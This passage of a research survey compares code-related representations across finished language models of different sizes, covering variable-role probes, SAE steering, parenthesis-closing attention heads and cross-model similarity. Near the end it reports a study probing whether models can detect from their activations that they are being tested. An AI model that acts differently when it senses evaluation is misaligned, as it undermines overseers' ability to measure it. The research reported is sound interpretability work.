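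## Code representations in finished models of different sizes

Few developers publish training checkpoints, but many release finished models in several sizes. Researchers can therefore compare finished models even when they can't study how those models developed. These comparisons are relevant to the two strongest claims from the first section, that a small and a large model use the same algorithm and that a representation is in the same place in both.

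Comparisons of finished models can't show how the models developed their representations. Two models that both track variables correctly may have learned to do so at different stages, or used different shortcuts along the way. A difference between finished models is also ambiguous. Xia and colleagues' 125M model went through the same stages as the larger models but stopped earlier, and someone who compared only the final checkpoints could have concluded that the models developed differently.

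### Eleven roles for a variable

The most detailed evidence on ordinary source code concerns variable roles, a classification that Jorma Sajaniemi developed in research on the psychology of programming. A role describes how a variable's value changes as the program runs. This fragment contains four of the eleven:

```python
best = 0
total = 0
for i in range(len(sales)):
    latest = sales[i]
    total += latest
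    if latest > best:
        best = latest
```

Here `i` is a stepper, which goes through a predictable series of values. `latest` is a most-recent holder, `total` is a gatherer, and `best` is a most-wanted holder, which keeps the best value found so far.

In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) used static analysis, which examines a program's structure without running it, to label all eleven roles in 126,926 source files in five programming languages. They then trained probes to recover the labels from the activations of five general models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B.

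A probe could score well by learning that gatherers often have names like `total`. To limit such clues, the researchers paired each variable that had a role with one that lacked it but came from the same language and had similar surroundings. They also recorded activations at an extra mention of the variable, which they inserted after the relevant statement. At the start of `total += latest`, the model has not yet processed what the program adds to `total`, so its activations there can't fully reflect the role.

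The probes were evaluated by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen variable with the role than to a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. On 4,238 matched pairs, the average AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.913 in all five models.

A harder test used edited programs in which the variable had lost its role. For example, if `total += latest` is changed to `total = latest`, `total` no longer accumulates anything. On 1,698 such pairs, the probes scored the original above the edited version with an accuracy of 0.813 to 0.877. A simple classifier given only the text of the code reached 0.750, so surface patterns could explain much of this result, but not all.

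The probes were much worse at detecting whether a variable had a role at all. With the threshold fixed in advance, they still assigned the old role to 68 to 71 percent of the edited variables.

### Names, languages and features

To check how much the probes depended on names, Vasson and colleagues replaced the names of the tested variables with neutral ones in 100 pairs per role. The probes' AUROC fell by only 0.6 to 1.7 points, to between 0.878 and 0.887. The AUROC of a classifier that used only the name fell from 0.602 to 0.492, about chance. The probes therefore don't depend much on the variable's own name, though they could still use other names and comments in the program.

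Results also varied by language. For steppers, AUROC ranged from 0.682 in JavaScript to 0.972 in Python. As with loss, a comparison of model sizes in Python alone may not hold for other languages.

SAE features captured less of this information. The best single feature for each role had an average AUROC of 0.722 to 0.782, and a combination of 64 features reached 0.853 to 0.878. Probes trained on SAE-reconstructed activations were 4.0 to 12.3 points less accurate on the edited programs. Two models could therefore represent a variable's behaviour differently without the difference appearing in their SAE features.

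### Gemma 3 4B and 12B

Two of the five models, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, come from the same family. The researchers probed both at about 25, 50, 65 and 85 percent of their depth. Given the ranges above, the two models' scores differ by at most 0.007 on matched pairs, which is negligible, and by at most 0.064 on edited programs, which could be substantial because the text-only classifier already reaches 0.750.

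On the matched pairs, the 4B model, Gemma 2 2B (which is from an earlier generation) and the models from other developers all look like excellent proxies for the 12B model. Because the score barely separates five such different models, it is weak evidence about the effects of size.

Labeling errors may partly explain why the scores are so close, because wrong labels would lower every model's score and could make the models look more alike than they are. When a human annotator checked 660 variables, the static analysis had found 68 percent of the roles the annotator assigned, and 86 percent of its labels were right. The sample deliberately included difficult cases, so these rates may not hold for the whole collection.

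Even with perfect labels, similar scores wouldn't prove that the models use the same mechanism. The researchers trained a separate probe for each model and layer, and each probe could use whatever predicted the labels. One model might represent that a variable accumulates values, while another might represent only the `+=` and the surrounding loop, and both probes could still do well on most programs. Averaging over eleven roles and four layers could also hide differences in particular roles.

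Vasson and colleagues asked twelve models directly whether a variable had a given role, with eight worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy rose with size in every family, including from Gemma 3 4B to 12B. Gemma 3 27B was right 72.1 percent of the time, 5.8 points more than the 12B model; guessing would give 50 percent. Larger models may just be better at following the prompt. Still, a smaller model can apparently contain about as much readable information as a larger one but be less able to use it.

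None of these is a dedicated code model. Vasson and colleagues cite a study by Anand and colleagues (2024) in which probes recovered the links between syntax and identifiers poorly, and often did worse on larger models than on smaller ones. Researchers could run the role probes within a single family of code models by using Qwen2.5-Coder, which Alibaba released in six sizes from 0.5B to 32B.

### Do the models use this information?

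Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by steering the model, which means adding a direction to its activations, or removing one, while it generates text. Vasson and colleagues steered three Gemma models with SAE features for five roles, using problems from the MBPP benchmark.

Steering Gemma 2 2B by adding a selected feature had little effect. On problems where the reference solution used a role and the model's usual solution did not, steering introduced the role only 10 to 19 percent of the time. Removing a feature often made the role disappear, but the resulting program rarely worked. Each case in the table is one feature removed on one problem.

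| Model | Problems solved without steering | Role disappeared | Role disappeared and program passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 33 of 121 | 41 of 91 cases | 2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14 of 121 | 72 of 109 cases | 4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 67 of 121 | 131 of 187 cases | 15 |

The 12B model solved far more problems to begin with, which may explain why the last column seems to favour it. The researchers warn against attributing differences in these experiments to model size, because the steering strengths were not comparable. Removing the chosen features produced working programs without the role only 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points more often than removing random features, and all the confidence intervals included zero.

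A separate experiment used practice problems to choose the steering strength, with the requirement that steering not reduce the number of working programs. In ten of eleven combinations of model and role, the best strength was zero. Either the models don't use these directions to choose a variable's role, or the directions also do other things that a working program needs. Either way, the experiments can't show that Gemma 3 4B and 12B use role information in the same way.

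Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features in Gemma 2 2B that indicate whether the program the model is about to write will be correct. Their best feature for predicting errors distinguished incorrect programs from correct ones only weakly, with an AUROC of about 0.6. It also had an F1 score of 0.821, which combines the share of errors caught (98.5 percent) with the share of flagged programs that were wrong (70.3 percent). The F1 score is less informative here because the paper's figures imply that about 70 percent of all the programs were wrong, so flagging every program would have scored about the same.

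Steering towards correct code fixed 4.04 percent of the wrong programs and broke 14.66 percent of the correct ones. Removing the steering feature broke 83.6 percent of correct programs, compared with 19.0 percent for a control feature. Many of the broken outputs were just comments or empty text, so the model may need this feature to write any code, correct or not. Tahimic and Cheng studied only one size, so their results don't show whether larger Gemma models have similar features.

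### Closing parentheses in seven models

A simpler task shows the components involved more clearly. After `print(str(str(454`, a model has to close three parentheses. The tokenizers of the models discussed below have separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so the model has to choose the correct token from these four.

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied this task in seven models, including four sizes of GPT-2. They multiplied each attention head's output by the readout to see which of the four tokens it favoured. They called a head's mechanism sound if it favoured the right token at least 70 percent of the time for more than one of the four counts. All the models were almost perfect at closing one or two parentheses, but they differed widely on three and four:

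| Model | Attention heads | Sound heads | Accuracy, three parentheses | Accuracy, four parentheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (124M) | 144 | 1 | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium (355M) | 384 | 2 | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large (774M) | 720 | 4 | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 1,200 | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | 2 | 100% | 1% |
| Code Llama 7B | 1,024 | 7 | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 4 | 100% | 83% |

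Every model has some sound heads, though they make up less than 1 percent of the total, and many less reliable components that promote wrong tokens. Miller, Rai and Yao's *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (2025) describes two heads in Code Llama 7B that attend to the innermost unclosed function call. Head 0 in layer 30 promotes the right number of parentheses, while head 24 in layer 27 always promotes two, even when another number is correct.

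According to Rai and colleagues, the models fail because such faulty mechanisms outweigh the sound ones. To test this, they multiplied the outputs of the most reliable heads by up to 2. Amplifying ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0 to about 100 percent on both three and four parentheses. Amplifying 60 heads brought every model close to 100 percent for every number of parentheses, except GPT-2 Small on four. Amplifying MLP neurons did little, especially in the smaller models.

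The same kinds of mechanism occur from 124M to 7B parameters, but the balance between them doesn't change steadily with size. GPT-2 Medium closes three parentheses correctly 93 percent of the time and GPT-2 XL never does, so using Medium as a proxy for XL would give the wrong prediction. GPT-2 Small and XL both score 0 percent on four parentheses, but amplifying a few heads corrects only XL. Rai and colleagues couldn't explain why this didn't work on Small, since its heads seemed about as reliable as those of Medium, which they could correct.

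Training on code made more difference than size. Code Llama 7B is Llama 2 7B with further training, mostly on code, which raised its accuracy on four parentheses from 1 to 87 percent. Head 0 in layer 30 is sound in both models, but it handles two of the four parenthesis counts in Llama 2 and all four in Code Llama. Two MLP neurons are also accurate on the same counts in both models. Mechanisms are rarely in exactly the same place in two models, and these are only because developers made Code Llama from Llama 2, a connection that separately trained models of different sizes don't have.

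Even within one model, more than one set of heads may be able to support the same task. In Pythia 6.9B, Rai and colleagues found two sets of four heads, with none in common, that could each raise accuracy on four parentheses to about 100 percent.

A method that fails on a small model may still work on a large one, so small models can be misleading proxies. As an alternative way to choose attention heads, the same study used circuit analysis to rank them by their effect on the answer. Amplifying the top-ranked heads worked well in models with more than a billion parameters, but not in the smaller GPT-2 models. In GPT-2 Medium, adding five of these heads to ten reliable ones cut accuracy from about 100 percent to 4 percent. The added heads perform intermediate steps, and amplifying them may have disrupted later steps.

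The prompts in these experiments differed only in a three-digit number and the number of nested calls. With more varied prompts, Miller and colleagues found that Code Llama 7B closed four parentheses correctly every time but three only 76.2 percent of the time, which reverses the order of difficulty seen in these experiments. All the errors were on lines with nine to eleven open parentheses. Before concluding that the relative difficulty of tasks differs between two model sizes, a researcher would have to check that the order doesn't depend on how deeply the calls are nested.

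### Similarity across whole models

Other researchers compare many representations at once, without choosing a task. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared how activations affect the output in 23 language models from 160M to 32B parameters. For each word *t*, they calculated the direction in a layer's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word:

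*v_t* = *J*ᵀ *u_t*

Here *u_t* is the word's row in the readout, and *J* is the average derivative of the final activations with respect to the activations in that layer. They then used CKA to test whether the directions for the same set of words are arranged similarly in different models. For example, if "cat" is close to "kitten" and far from "invoice" in one model, the same should hold in the other.

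Late layers of models from different families had an average similarity of 0.78. Much of this similarity comes from the readout, since the readout rows alone gave 0.64. Similarity rose by 0.05 for every tenfold increase in parameters, but most of the rise occurred below about 1 billion parameters, and similarity then levelled off.

This gives some support for choosing a proxy with at least 1B parameters, but only two of the five families, Pythia and Qwen3, included models smaller than that. Small Pythia models also deteriorate late in training (see the previous section), which could lower the similarity of their final checkpoints for reasons other than size.

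Murphy and Brostow also tested whether a direction from one model could steer another. They fitted a rotation between two models using 6,000 words, then used it to transfer the directions of 300 other words. The transferred directions changed the second model's predictions in much the same way as its own directions, with a correlation of 0.72 in late layers. But they paired models of similar size, so the result doesn't show that directions transfer from a small model to a large one. They also used only English words.

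The same approach could give a better comparison of Gemma 3 4B and 12B. A researcher could fit a rotation between the two models' activations on ordinary code, transfer the 4B model's probe for gatherers to the 12B model, and test it on the edited programs. If the probe still worked, that would be much stronger evidence of a shared representation than finding that two separately trained probes score similarly.

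### Agreement on broad differences

Models whose representations are highly similar overall can also differ in the details. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, measured the distances between the activations for thousands of sentences in each of 16 models, then correlated each model's distances with those of the other models. The average correlation was about 0.53 across all pairs of sentences from ordinary web text, but about 0.10 when they counted only the closest 0.5 percent of neighbours for each sentence.

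The models therefore agree fairly well on which sentences are very different, but much less on how similar ones differ. Some of this gap may be statistical, because the distances between near neighbours vary so little that small errors can change their order. Half of the models were encoders such as BERT, which learn by filling in missing words. None of the models had more than 7B parameters, and the study did not compare sizes.

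In code, small differences are often the important ones. Two versions of the four-line program from the first section, one with `b = a` and one with `b = 4`, are nearly identical as text but print different numbers. Two models could both represent these versions as unlike a web page and still differ in how they represent the value of `b`.

A second experiment makes this more of a concern. Wu and Khosla gave one model the original sentences and the other model altered versions. Swapping the subject and object, such as changing "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president", barely changed the similarity between models. Adding or removing a negation reduced it from 0.43 to 0.18. In most of these tests, similarity depended more on which words were present than on how they were related. In code, `a = b` and `b = a` also contain the same tokens, but a model must distinguish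 them to track variables.

There is also some doubt about how much global similarity grows with model size. Wu and Khosla cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who found that after correcting for model width and the choice of layers, the trend towards greater global similarity in larger models mostly disappeared, while the trend in nearest neighbours remained. Murphy and Brostow used a version of CKA that corrects for one source of bias, but the trend they found was small. Their comparison would be worth repeating using nearest neighbours, and with pairs of programs that differ in a single assignment.

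### The same information at a different depth

Even when two models represent the same property, probes may read it best at different depths. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* examined how well probes could tell from a model's activations whether it was being tested, using 11 models from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 families. In both Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the layer where probes did this best was late in the smaller models and early in the larger ones.

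This is a problem for the convention of matching layers by relative depth. A researcher who found the best layer in a small Qwen model and probed the same relative position in a large one could wrongly conclude that the large model represents the property less clearly. Evaluation awareness has little to do with code, though, and the best layer for other properties may not shift this way.

A coding task, closing parentheses, gives similar reason for caution. In the three smaller GPT-2 models, the sound heads for this task are all between about 60 and 75 percent of the way through the layers. In GPT-2 XL, they are spread from 27 to 88 percent. Pythia 6.9B, which has 32 layers, has two in layer 10 and one each in layers 29 and 30. A search limited to the depths that worked in GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large would have missed two of the four in GPT-2 XL and all four in Pythia.

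Vasson and colleagues probed all their models at similar relative depths and averaged the results, so their main scores can't show whether variable roles also shift. Probing every layer of Gemma 3 4B and 12B would show this for one pair of models and take much less compute than retraining either one.
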